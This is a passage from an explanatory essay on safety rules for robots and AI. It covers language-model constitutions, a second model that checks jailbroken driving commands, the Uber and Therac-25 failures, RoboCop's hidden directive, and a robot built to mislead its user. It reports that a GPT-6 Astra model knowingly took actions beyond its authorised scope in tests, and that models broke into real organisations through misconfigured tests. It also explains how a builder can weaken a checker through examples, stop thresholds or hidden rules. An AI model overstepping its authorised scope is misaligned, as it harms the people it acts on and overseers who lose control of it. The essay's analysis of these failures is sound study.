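There is a strong case for letting robots read rules when the rules contain words that are hard to define. Earlier builders had to turn "harm" into measurements, and every definition left something out. A language model has learned from a vast number of examples of how people use the word. When Sermanet and colleagues tried a constitution that said only "Do no harm", the model agreed with people 86.3% of the time in the normal run, about as often as it did with most of the long lists. It could recognise that a vaccination is acceptable or that a sheet of steel sticks out of the gripper, though nobody had written code for either case.

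This success also shows how little the written rule contributes. The three words "Do no harm" don't define harm, so the definition must come from the model's training, as Sermanet and colleagues also suggest. A company that installs this rule in its robots is mostly relying on whoever trained the model. Mathematics runs these robots, as it does the ones in Asimov's stories, but nobody designed it to express the law.

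Agreement of 86% is also far too low to keep a person safe. A robot that faced a hundred decisions a day as hard as those on the benchmark would get about 14 wrong, allowing some dangerous actions and refusing some harmless ones, such as cutting a banana. Most everyday decisions are easier than that, and models have improved since. Still, a builder who replaced the arm's distance check with a model would cover more kinds of danger with a check that fails more often.

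A machine can also understand a rule and not follow it, just as drivers who speed usually know the limit. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI dropped the model's October release after it tended in tests to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in British government tests, which used simulations without OpenAI's usual safeguards, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. Explaining the scope more clearly would not have helped in those cases.

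A better remedy is to have one model act and another check. Sermanet and colleagues tested this with seven dangerous driving commands, such as hitting a pedestrian or running a stop sign, that other researchers had obtained by jailbreaking a model. They showed each command to a second model along with pictures of the road. The second model caught all seven with some constitutions and five with a version of Asimov's laws. It also caught all seven without any constitution when its instructions asked it to reason step by step and warned it about tricks, so much of the protection seems to come from having a second check. Seven commands are too few to rank the constitutions, but the design makes sense because the second model has no task to finish and isn't shown the story used to jailbreak the first.

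The checking model still needs to know the facts. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot told to deliver the cake on its back to someone, when the package is actually a bomb. If the robot knows only the wording of the order, no constitution will help. The robots that poisoned the milk in *The Naked Sun* understood the First Law perfectly well, but they were in the same position.

### What the builder can still change

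A rule in plain language is easy for outsiders to read and for builders to edit. Before giving Asimov's laws to their robots, Ahn and colleagues removed the clause about inaction, because the robots could do little to rescue anyone. They also swapped the second and third laws, so that a robot's own safety came before obedience, because people were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people. Both changes are reasonable for an office robot, and Ahn and colleagues explained them in an appendix. A manufacturer could make the same changes in a minute without telling anyone, much as someone at xAI altered the instructions of its chatbot Grok.

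The rest of the instructions matter as much as the constitution. Ahn and colleagues' rules forbade tasks involving "living things" and electrical objects, but the example decisions given to the model in the same instructions approved watering a plant and putting beans into a coffee grinder. Ahn and colleagues presumably meant to allow both, since a person would carry out the task by remote control. A model learns from the examples as well as the rules, so a builder could weaken a rule without changing its wording by adding a few examples that break it.

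Sermanet and colleagues' checking model also estimates how likely a violation is, and it gave 0% for cutting the banana and 92% for cutting the hand. Somebody has to choose the score at which the robot stops, and the factory manager who was tired of needless stops could raise it. Setting it at 95% would let the robot cut the hand, even though the constitution would still contain the rule "I should avoid harming living things".

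When a builder puts the rule into the training instead, users can't remove it by editing the instructions, but they also can't see whether it is there. The builder can publish one constitution and train on another, or use the published one for only a small part of the training. Reading the published document wouldn't reveal this, so some researchers audit trained models directly.

Sermanet and colleagues suggest protecting a constitution from tampering by computing a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and regularly comparing it with the hash of an official copy. This would catch an intruder who rewrote the rules on one robot, but not a builder who controls the official copy. The hash also would not change if somebody replaced the model, raised the stopping score to 95%, or deleted the line of ordinary code that stops the robot when the model answers "reject".

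## What happens when builders are careless or leave the rule out?

Real machines have lacked working safety rules mostly for mundane reasons. Some builders tried to program a rule and did it badly. Some dropped a rule that was slowing their work down. Others never wanted one, because they were building a weapon or thought safety cost too much. Builders can do all of this without concealing a rule.

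### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental system, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

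The sensors had picked her up in plenty of time. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her from then on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened next from the car's records. This table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

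| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
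| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. The typical goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along that lane. But whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. Each time it reclassified the woman, it lost the record of her walking steadily towards the car's lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary.

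The word "pedestrian" never appears in the table. According to the NTSB, the system's design made no allowance for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber knew about jaywalkers. Its training course for operators included dummies that simulated them, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones during tests. The factory arm hit a worker with a sheet of steel because nobody had thought of the steel, whereas the people who trained Uber's operators had thought of jaywalkers, but the software didn't account for them.

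### One second without braking

Uber's software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, then did nothing for one second, as Uber had designed it to.

Uber called this one-second delay "action suppression". It applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the system checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over, but got no alert that this was happening. If the danger remained after the delay, the system checked whether braking as hard as its limits allowed could still prevent the collision. If it could, the system braked that hard. If it couldn't, the system sounded an alarm and began to slow down gently. In Tempe, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

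Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so it left emergencies to the operator. The factory manager who didn't want 990 needless stops a day had the same worry.

The suppressed second probably mattered less than the software's discarding of the woman's earlier positions, though it is the most shocking detail in the case. The car's recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from her when the second began. Uber's limits made the brakes build up so gradually that braking immediately would have reduced the speed of the impact only from 39 to about 35 miles per hour. Under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have hit her at about 23 miles per hour. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was about 50 metres away. It could have stopped in about 42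 metres within the old limits, leaving aside any delay in the system.

### The safeguards that Uber removed

The Volvo had factory-installed emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but the margin is large.

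Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for the arrangement. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. These problems could be solved, but nobody had done so before putting the cars on public roads. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority.

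Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. A camera was filming her, but the NTSB found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever checked her recordings.

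The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. They said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, and attributed both to an "inadequate safety culture". The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its software relied on an alert operator, but Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, which gave operators reason to relax. The NTSB calls this effect automation complacency.

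The Tempe crash therefore involved both an error and several choices. Uber's engineers tried to write software that avoided people, but failed. Its managers chose to use one operator instead of two, and the company accepted driving without Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for jaywalkers, and it removed action suppression. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This result is reassuring about this crash, but the engineers had just spent months studying it, so the result is much weaker evidence that the software would handle the next case its programmers hadn't listed.

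### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had placed similar trust in software in the 1980s. Its Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson, who ran the N-version experiment with Knight, investigated the accidents with Clark Turner and published the results in 1993.

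The Therac-25 could treat a patient directly with a weak beam of electrons. It could also fire a beam roughly 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the target in and out of the beam. The essential safety rule was that the strong beam must never fire unless the target was in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that enforced this rule whatever the software did. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to enforce the rule.

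At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The program checked the turntable only if a counter was not zero, and it added one to the counter on every pass through a loop. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the program skipped the check.

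The Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler fault, but nobody had noticed because the machine's hardware interlocks shut it down before the fault could hurt anyone. Years of safe operation had made the software look reliable, when in fact the interlocks were preventing injuries. AECL's safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion.

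Robot builders are right to keep the emergency brake in ordinary code, out of the language model's reach. But even a narrow rule in ordinary code needs a second safeguard that doesn't depend on the same program. The Therac-25's safety rule was about as narrow as the cash machine's withdrawal limit, and it ran on ordinary code and still failed. Similar carelessness can also let software escape when it controls no motor or beam. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured security tests had let its models break into three real organisations, Anadolu Agency reported.

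### Half a law is easier to work with

In "Little Lost Robot", officials want the inaction clause removed because it is a nuisance, and nobody makes a programming error. Their staff can safely tolerate radiation for a while, but the same radiation ruins a robot's brain, so robots that rush in to save people destroy themselves. The robots are right by their own reasoning, because a worker might forget to leave in time.

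The manufacturer supplies several robots with the shortened law and keeps the change secret. A worker loses his temper with one of them and tells it to get lost. It obeys by hiding among 62 ordinary robots that look just like it. Susan Calvin, the robopsychologist, has a weight dropped towards a man to see which robot fails to help, but the modified one has worked out what she is looking for and runs forward with the rest. She eventually finds it, and it tries to attack her.

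The story is no better as evidence about engineering than Asimov's others, but the officials' motives are realistic. They could see that the rule led to wrecked robots every day. Nobody could see the harm from dropping it until later, and most of that harm fell on people who had no part in the decision.

Tesla made a similar decision about stop signs. In October 2020, it updated the test version of its driver-assistance software with a feature that let cars roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, although traffic law requires a full stop. Tesla had evidently thought about the danger, because the feature worked only where every road into the junction had a stop sign and a limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and only if the car detected no moving cars nearby and no pedestrians or cyclists. After meetings with the US road safety regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in early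 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, said there had been no safety issue.

Tesla's software, unlike Uber's, did what its builders wanted, which was to break a rule that many human drivers also break. The students who programmed the speed limit to the letter would have understood that choice. Tesla could argue that it had kept to the intent of the stop sign and relaxed only the wording.

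The argument is weak because Tesla's program could only check whether the cameras had detected a cyclist, not whether one was there. A driver who stops completely gets another moment to see a cyclist he missed, and the exception took that moment away when the cameras had missed one. Tesla also had no authority to change traffic law, just as Colorado's programmers had none to change the rules on Medicaid.

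### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, claims that the company dropped safeguards on a much larger scale. He sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that Figure AI dismissed his safety proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, and then fired him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure AI denies his claims.

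Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* details Gruendel's complaint. Gruendel says that when he arrived at Figure AI, the company had no formal safety procedures, no incident-reporting system and no process for assessing risks from its robots. He says that in tests in July 2025, a robot struck with twenty times the force that causes pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Another robot allegedly malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

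He also says the company dropped safeguards. It allegedly stopped work on an emergency stop button for the robots its employees worked beside and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic", a phrase *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) quotes from the complaint. Gruendel had written a safety plan that the company showed to two prospective investors. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports Gruendel's claim that executives "gutted" the plan in the same month that a big investment round closed.

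Figure AI told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction. He also says that about five weeks before firing him, it gave him a raise of $10,000 a year and a note praising his work. If that is true, it is hard to reconcile with poor performance. Gruendel had publicly praised the company's "safety-forward approach" on LinkedIn in June 2025, but this is weak evidence for Figure AI because he was writing about a battery, and employees rarely criticise their employers there.

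Much of this should be possible to check, because a raise, a message to the chief executive, force measurements and two versions of a safety plan would all leave records that a court can demand. No court had tested any of the claims when the suit became public.

The complaint's most important allegation for safety rules is that the chief executive and the chief engineer expressed a dislike of written product requirements. Without a written rule, a company has nothing to turn into a formula or test the robot against, and no document to show later that somebody dropped the rule.

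### Builders who never wanted the rule

The science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer doubts that companies will ever put anything like Asimov's laws into their machines. In an essay on the laws, he argues that developing artificial intelligence is a business and that businesses have little interest in fundamental safeguards. He cites the tobacco, car and nuclear industries, and says that none of them called for such safeguards at the outset, all resisted safeguards that outsiders tried to impose, and none accepted an absolute ban on harming people.

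The last of these claims is the most likely to be true, but it is weaker evidence of what companies want than it seems. No carmaker could accept an absolute ban on harm and go on selling cars, and the factory arm could not do useful work under one either. Resistance to outside rules is better evidence, and American carmakers did fight for years against rules on airbags.

Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, argues that military funders want the opposite of all three laws. Armies put missiles on drones to harm people. They don't want their robots to take orders from just anyone, and Singer asks whether Osama bin Laden should be able to command Singer's own robot. They also send robots on dangerous missions so that the enemy will destroy a machine instead of a soldier, and a strong instinct for self-preservation would defeat that purpose. Since the military pays for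 much robotics research, Singer expects its wishes to matter. He would rather ask about the ethics of the people who build and buy the machines, and in 2009 he saw no code of ethics for young roboticists to turn to.

The writer David Langford had made a similar point as a joke in 1985 by rewriting the laws for the robots that governments were likely to buy. His First Law protects authorised government personnel and requires the robot to kill intruders. His Second Law requires it to obey authorised personnel unless their orders conflict with the Third. His Third Law requires it to defend itself with lethal weapons because a robot is "bloody expensive".

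Langford's parody is more accurate than Singer's argument in one respect. An army that rejects the First Law still wants many safety rules, such as one against firing on its own soldiers. It wants a First Law that protects fewer people. The US Army helped fund Arkin's governor for armed drones, though funding research doesn't commit an army to using the results. Langford and Singer disagree about the Third Law, and each is right about some machines. A bomb-disposal robot is meant to be blown up in a person's place, while Asimov's Speedy was too expensive to lose.

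### When safety sells

Force-limited industrial arms count against Sawyer's argument. Such an arm stops when it meets unexpected resistance, so factories can often use it without a cage. The Danish company Universal Robots sold its first one in 2008. Since 2016, an international specification, ISO/TS 15066, has set force limits for different parts of the body, based largely on when pressure begins to hurt. For a hand trapped against a surface, the limit is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms.

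The limits make the arm move more slowly and lift less than a caged one. But a cage takes up floor space and keeps people away from work they could share with the machine. For a small workshop, an arm that can stand next to a person may be the only kind worth buying, so the safety rule is the reason it sells. Factory owners are also legally responsible for injured workers, which gives them another reason to ask for the limits.

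Companies sometimes protect people who aren't their customers. Volvo, for example, fitted brakes that respond to pedestrians. It has marketed its cars as safe for decades, and since 2016 the testing organisation Euro NCAP has included pedestrian braking in its published ratings, so buyers can compare makers.

Uber had neither incentive in Tempe. It had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months before the crash, no one was rating the cars, and Arizona did not require it to submit a safety plan before testing. Needless braking disrupted Uber's testing, but the harm from failing to brake fell first on the woman in the road, who had no say in where Uber set the limits.

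A humanoid robot in a private home would endanger the people who bought it, so its maker ought to have a strong reason to limit its force. But buyers will pay for a force limit only if they can tell which robots have one, and robots with and without it may look identical in the shop.

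## What does Directive 4 in RoboCop show about dishonest builders?

A buyer who can't tell whether a robot has a force limit also can't tell whether it has an extra rule. The best-known extra rule in fiction is Directive 4 in *RoboCop*, Paul Verhoeven's 1987 satirical science fiction film. A manager adds it to a robot policeman and keeps it secret, even from the policeman.

### Three public directives and a classified one

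In the film's near-future Detroit, a company called Omni Consumer Products (OCP) runs the police under contract. Bob Morton, an OCP manager, has the body of a murdered officer, Alex Murphy, rebuilt as an armoured cyborg called RoboCop. OCP believes it has erased Murphy's memory. It gives him three Prime Directives: "Serve the public trust", "Protect the innocent" and "Uphold the law". When Morton asks for his directives, RoboCop recites all three. The list also has a fourth entry, marked "Classified".

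RoboCop later arrests a gang leader, who confesses to working for Dick Jones, the second most powerful person at OCP. RoboCop goes to Jones's office, plays him the confession and tries to arrest him, but RoboCop's programming stops him. Filmsite's *RoboCop (1987)*, a scene-by-scene account, quotes Jones's explanation: "Any attempt to arrest a senior officer of OCP results in shutdown." Jones adds that OCP can't have its products turning against it. Believing himself safe, he admits that he had Morton killed and sets another robot on RoboCop.

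RoboCop escapes, badly damaged. In the final scene he walks into an OCP board meeting and plays the directors a recording of Jones's admission. Jones grabs a gun and takes the chairman hostage. The chairman fires Jones, so Directive 4 no longer protects him. RoboCop then shoots Jones, who falls out of a window to his death.

### How Directive 4 works

An attempt to arrest someone in the protected group triggers Directive 4. Filmsite describes Jones as activating the directive, but by Jones's own account it works automatically, so it would protect him even while he slept.

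Directive 4 protects all of OCP's senior officers, though Dick Jones presumably cares only about himself. The film doesn't explain why he chose the whole category, but a rule about company officers would be easier to defend than one that named only him. OCP also has a legitimate reason to want such a rule, since another of its robots recently shot an employee in the boardroom.

Jones says the directive causes "shutdown", but the RoboCop wiki on Fandom points out that RoboCop never shuts down. He can't make the arrest, but he can still move, record and run away. Jones calls the directive his own contribution to RoboCop's psychological profile, so either he misdescribed his own rule or the implementation doesn't match the rule.

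The fourth directive is concealed even from RoboCop. He can see that it exists, but he doesn't learn what it says until he triggers it. If he had known, he could have given the recording to a human officer and let her make the arrest. A machine that doesn't know its own rules also can't reveal them to anyone who asks.

Directive 4 takes precedence over "Uphold the law", although it comes later in the list. A reader used to Asimov's laws, where the first law outranks the second, would guess the opposite. In the notation of temporal logic, "Uphold the law" requires roughly this:

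always ( strong evidence against *x* → arrest *x* )

With Directive 4 added, RoboCop instead follows this rule:

always ( strong evidence against *x*, and *x* is not a senior officer of OCP → arrest *x* )

The two formulas require the same behaviour towards almost everyone. Suppose OCP has 20 senior officers in a city of a million people. An inspector who staged arrests of 1,000 people chosen at random would have about a 2% chance of including one of the 20. RoboCop would pass nearly every such inspection, and his three public directives would be unchanged.

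A company could adopt a rule like Directive 4 openly. David Langford's joke version of the First Law explicitly protects authorised government personnel, and voters could object to it. If OCP had told Detroit that its police robot would never arrest an OCP executive, the city could have refused the robot or kept human officers to arrest executives. Jones conceals the exemption, so the city can do neither.

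### The loophole in Jones's rule

Jones wants immunity from arrest. His rule covers "a senior officer of OCP", so it protects him only as long as he has the job. Once the chairman fires him, "Protect the innocent" and "Uphold the law" apply to him as they would to anyone else holding a hostage at gunpoint. Whoever can hire and fire at OCP can give or remove Jones's protection, which he can't have intended.

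The rule also doesn't stop RoboCop from collecting evidence. Jones confesses to murder in front of a machine that records everything it hears. He realises this only afterwards, when he complains to the gang leader that RoboCop's memory is admissible in court.

In one respect, Directive 4 is broader in practice than in its wording. Jones mentions only arrests, but RoboCop tells the board that he cannot act against Jones at all. Fandom gives the *RoboCop 3* wording as "Never oppose an OCP officer", which is closer to how the directive works in the first film.

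A dishonest builder therefore has the same problem as an honest one when he turns what he wants into a rule, because the rule may cover too little or too much. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because he can't ask a lawyer and a computer scientist to check his specification, as the researchers did in the speed-limit experiment. A colleague who checked Directive 4 might have asked Jones what would happen if he lost his job.

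This loophole offers the public little reassurance, because it works only when Jones threatens the one man who can dismiss him, in front of a robot that is waiting to act. Until then, the directive lets Jones go free after a murder.

### A careless robot and a sabotaged one

Jones also has his own robot, ED-209, which he hopes to sell to the military as well as the police. At its first demonstration, a junior executive called Kinney points a pistol at it, as instructed. The robot orders him to put the weapon down within 20 seconds. He drops it, but the robot keeps counting and then shoots him dead. Jones calls this "only a glitch".

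ED-209 is the film's example of a carelessly built robot. Its rule is reasonable, and its builders evidently meant the robot to follow it, since Jones is unlikely to have arranged for it to kill a colleague in front of the chairman. The film doesn't reveal whether the robot fails to detect that Kinney has dropped the gun or its program doesn't use the information. Later, while chasing RoboCop, ED-209 falls down a flight of stairs because nobody designed its feet for them.

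A single demonstration exposes the fault in ED-209, and Jones wants it fixed because it loses him his place as the supplier of the city's police robot. Jones added Directive 4 himself, and he has every reason to leave it in place, since it benefits him and stays hidden in every demonstration. More testing would have helped with ED-209, but it would have caught Directive 4 only if the testers had thought to have RoboCop try to arrest an executive.

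*RoboCop 2* (1990) shows a different kind of sabotage. Juliette Faxx, a psychologist at OCP, wants the company to choose her project over RoboCop. When he needs repairs, she gives him more than 300 new directives, which together make him useless as a policeman. Fandom lists some of them, including "Restrain hostile feelings", "Avoid interpersonal conflicts", "Seek non-violent solutions" and "Don't rush traffic lights".

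Most of Faxx's rules would look harmless to a reviewer who read them one at a time. The damage comes from their number and how they combine. Three hundred rules make 44,850 pairs, any of which might conflict. "Avoid interpersonal conflicts" is good advice for an office worker, but an officer who follows it can't stop an armed robbery. Faxx hides her motive but doesn't need to hide the rules. RoboCop's maintenance staff can't find a way to remove them without killing him, so he gives himself a massive electric shock, which erases all his directives, including the original three.

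### What a film can establish

*RoboCop* is good evidence that the idea of a hidden rule is coherent. A single consistent story is enough to show that a machine can have sound public rules, follow them in nearly every case, and still contain an exception that defeats their purpose. The film also separates a robot's reliability from its builder's honesty, which buyers tend to confuse. The robot that kills an employee by mistake is much less useful to a criminal than the one that works.

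The film can't show how often real builders do this or how hard it would be. Edward Neumeier, who conceived it, was satirising the business culture of the 1980s, and he needed a villain and a twist. RoboCop also has a human brain, so engineers couldn't copy the way a directive stops him from moving his arm.

Real cases are the only evidence of how often companies conceal rules. Two roboticists have tested in a laboratory how hard it is to turn a helpful robot against its user.

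### Two robots and a shell game

In a 2014 interview on the *Today* programme, the presenter Justin Webb asked the roboticist Alan Winfield whether someone who can make an ethical robot can also make an unethical one. Winfield recalls in *The Dark side of Ethical Robots* (2016) that he knew the answer was yes but didn't realise how easy it would be until his colleague Dieter Vanderelst ran an experiment. The two describe the experiment in a paper also titled *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016).

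They start from an imaginary scene in which you are playing a shell game against a swindler and must pick the cup with a ball under it. Your robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision. If you reach for the wrong cup, he stops you and points to the correct one.

For the laboratory version, Vanderelst and Winfield used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. A red one played the human and a blue one played Walter. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one wrong. Only the blue robot had information about which was which. A robot pressed a button by walking onto it.

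The blue robot had an *Ethical Layer*, a component that checks a robot's possible actions against ethical rules before its ordinary control program carries one out. It is related to the consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues verified, which could make a robot bump into a person to keep them from falling into a hole. *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics* (2019) reports that, in earlier tests, a Nao with an Ethical Layer had protected another robot in tasks based on Asimov's laws.

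About once a second, the Ethical Layer went through three steps:

1. It listed five candidate actions: walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, point to the right button, or do nothing.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed that the "human" was heading for whichever button lay closest to her direction of travel, but would go to the other one if the robot pointed to it. If the two robots' paths would bring them within half a metre of each other, it assumed that they would stop there.
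3. It gave each outcome a score and chose the action with the highest, provided that the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 0.2.

The score comes from this formula:

*q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the distance in metres between a robot's final position and the wrong button, and *e* is about 2.718. The formula turns any distance into a number *q* between 0 and 1. At the wrong button, *d* is 0 and *q* is about 0.08. At 25 centimetres *q* is exactly 0.5, and at half a metre it is 0.92. If the buttons are 2 metres apart, *q* at the correct button is so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter.

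The layer calculates one score for the "human" and another for the robot. A single line of code then determines which to use:

- For a helpful robot, *q* is the human's score.
- For a competitive robot, *q* is the robot's own score.
- For an aggressive robot, *q* is the human's score with a minus sign in front.

Suppose the "human" is walking towards the wrong button, and the robot is standing midway between the buttons and out of her way. Suppose also that if the robot walks to the wrong button, it gets there first and she stops half a metre short. The five actions then score as follows:

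| Robot's action | Helpful | Competitive | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 | 0.9994 | −0.08 |
| Point to the correct button | 1.00 | 0.9994 | −1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | 0.08 | 0.9994 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the correct button | 0.08 | 1.0000 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the wrong button | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |

The helpful robot points to the correct button, and she changes course. The competitive robot walks to the correct button itself and lets her lose. The aggressive robot has three equally good options because she is already losing, and in the experiment it did nothing.

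When she starts towards the correct button, the aggressive robot points to the wrong one, because this lowers her score from nearly 1 to 0.08 and so raises its own from nearly −1 to −0.08. She turns round and loses. The robot gains nothing from this and never goes to the correct button itself.

All three robots predict her movements in the same way. The aggressive robot can mislead her only because it knows where she is going and that she trusts its advice, and the helpful robot needs the same knowledge to help her. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that, in general, the better an ethical robot understands people's preferences and weaknesses, the more an unscrupulous manufacturer can do with it.

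Even the helpful robot's score doesn't quite match the intent, because it measures only the distance from the wrong button and gives no reward for pressing the correct one. A "human" who stopped half a metre from the wrong button and pressed nothing would score 0.92. For the competitive robot, winning scores only 0.0006 more than standing still. The formula mainly rewards not losing, but it works in this game because the robot takes the highest-scoring option, however small its lead.

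### From a minus sign to a hidden rule

The aggressive robot isn't a complete counterpart of Directive 4, because it has no trigger. It misleads its user in every game, and anyone who watched it play twice would notice. A dishonest builder would write something more like this:

If the stake is over £100, *q* is minus the human's score. Otherwise, *q* is the human's score.

The robot would help in every demonstration with small stakes, so its owner would come to trust it, and then it would work against the owner when the stakes were large. If the builder also owned the casino, he would have a motive as clear as Jones's. Vanderelst and Winfield didn't test a robot like this, but building one would take only one more condition in the code.

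Neither a force limit nor an emergency brake would stop the robot from harming its user by pointing its arm in the wrong direction, because that movement is physically as safe as pointing it in the right one.

### How far the experiment goes

The experiment was very small. Vanderelst and Winfield show 18 runs, three for each of the three robots with each of the "human's" two first choices. Overhead cameras tracked both robots' positions, so the blue one didn't have to work them out itself.

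The most important limitation is that the "human" was a machine that couldn't become suspicious and always went where the blue robot pointed. A person who had lost two games by following Walter's advice would probably start ignoring it, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a robot could mislead people.

The number of runs matters less for the claim about the code, because putting a minus sign in front of a set of scores reverses their order however many runs there were. But the change is easy only because the robot's whole concern for the "human" is in one number.

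Some readers made this objection in the comments on Winfield's post. One suggested spreading the ethical checks over separate systems, such as a processor wired directly into the motors that would stop any movement about to hurt somebody. Another proposed combining the tests of whether an action is ethical and whether it works into one score, so that reversing the score would make the robot incompetent as well as malicious.

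Both ideas could stop an intruder who can change only one line, but they would do much less to stop a builder, who designs the separate systems and can change them all. Jones uses his authority to add a directive to RoboCop without hacking him.

### Winfield's change of mind

In 2016, Winfield still thought people should build ethical robots. He believed the benefits "far outweigh the risks", and that with driverless cars there might be no choice. He hoped to make it impossible to hack a robot's ethics, for instance by having the robot check its rules with a secure server.

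Two years later, Winfield was no longer sure. The version of the paper that Vanderelst (2018) presented at a conference in New Orleans ends with "serious doubts" about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Winfield explained the change by describing three risks in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018).

He considered hacking the most serious risk, because an intruder who reached the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars could turn the cars into weapons. He also worried that a user or support engineer might choose a dangerous setting on a robot with adjustable ethics, by mistake or on purpose. He thought the best protection against that was not to offer the settings. The third risk was a manufacturer that built in bad behaviour to exploit its customers.

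Winfield accepts that people can also misuse a robot that has no ethical rules, but he thinks such a robot is much harder to turn into a weapon because the attacker would have to write the harmful behaviour himself. In an ethical robot, a few lines of code control how it treats people, so an attacker knows exactly what to change.

This point is reasonable for his own robots but less convincing for cars. Any driverless car needs to detect pedestrians and predict their movements, whether or not its makers call the software ethical. If its planning program subtracts points for a predicted collision, an attacker can change the minus sign to a plus. The trained factory arm, which loses 100 points for striking a person, has no Ethical Layer either, yet its builder could turn the penalty into a reward by changing one character and retraining the arm.

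The competitive robot in the experiment illustrates the same point. It plays the game well without taking the "human's" score into account, so it has no ethical rule for anyone to corrupt. Leaving out the ethics would rule out the helpful robot but still allow the competitive one.

Winfield and other researchers debate related questions in separate contributions to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). The philosopher Erica Neely remarks that almost any object can be misused. Somebody could drop a heavy object out of a window onto a person, but nobody insists that all objects be light. She was arguing that preventing misuse is a poor reason to build ethical machines, but her comparison also weakens the case for avoiding them. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, says that possible misuse is no reason to stop the research. Winfield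 repeats that ethical robots are "unusually vulnerable", because the few lines of code that hold their rules are a single point of failure.

Poulsen's own design partly addresses his concern. He wants built-in safety always to override a robot's ethical decisions. His example is an electric wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls but locks him out if he is about to hit someone. If an intruder reversed the wheelchair's ethical score, the sensors would still stop it. This safeguard works like a programmed brake around a trained controller and has the same gap, since it wouldn't prevent the wheelchair from giving its user bad advice.

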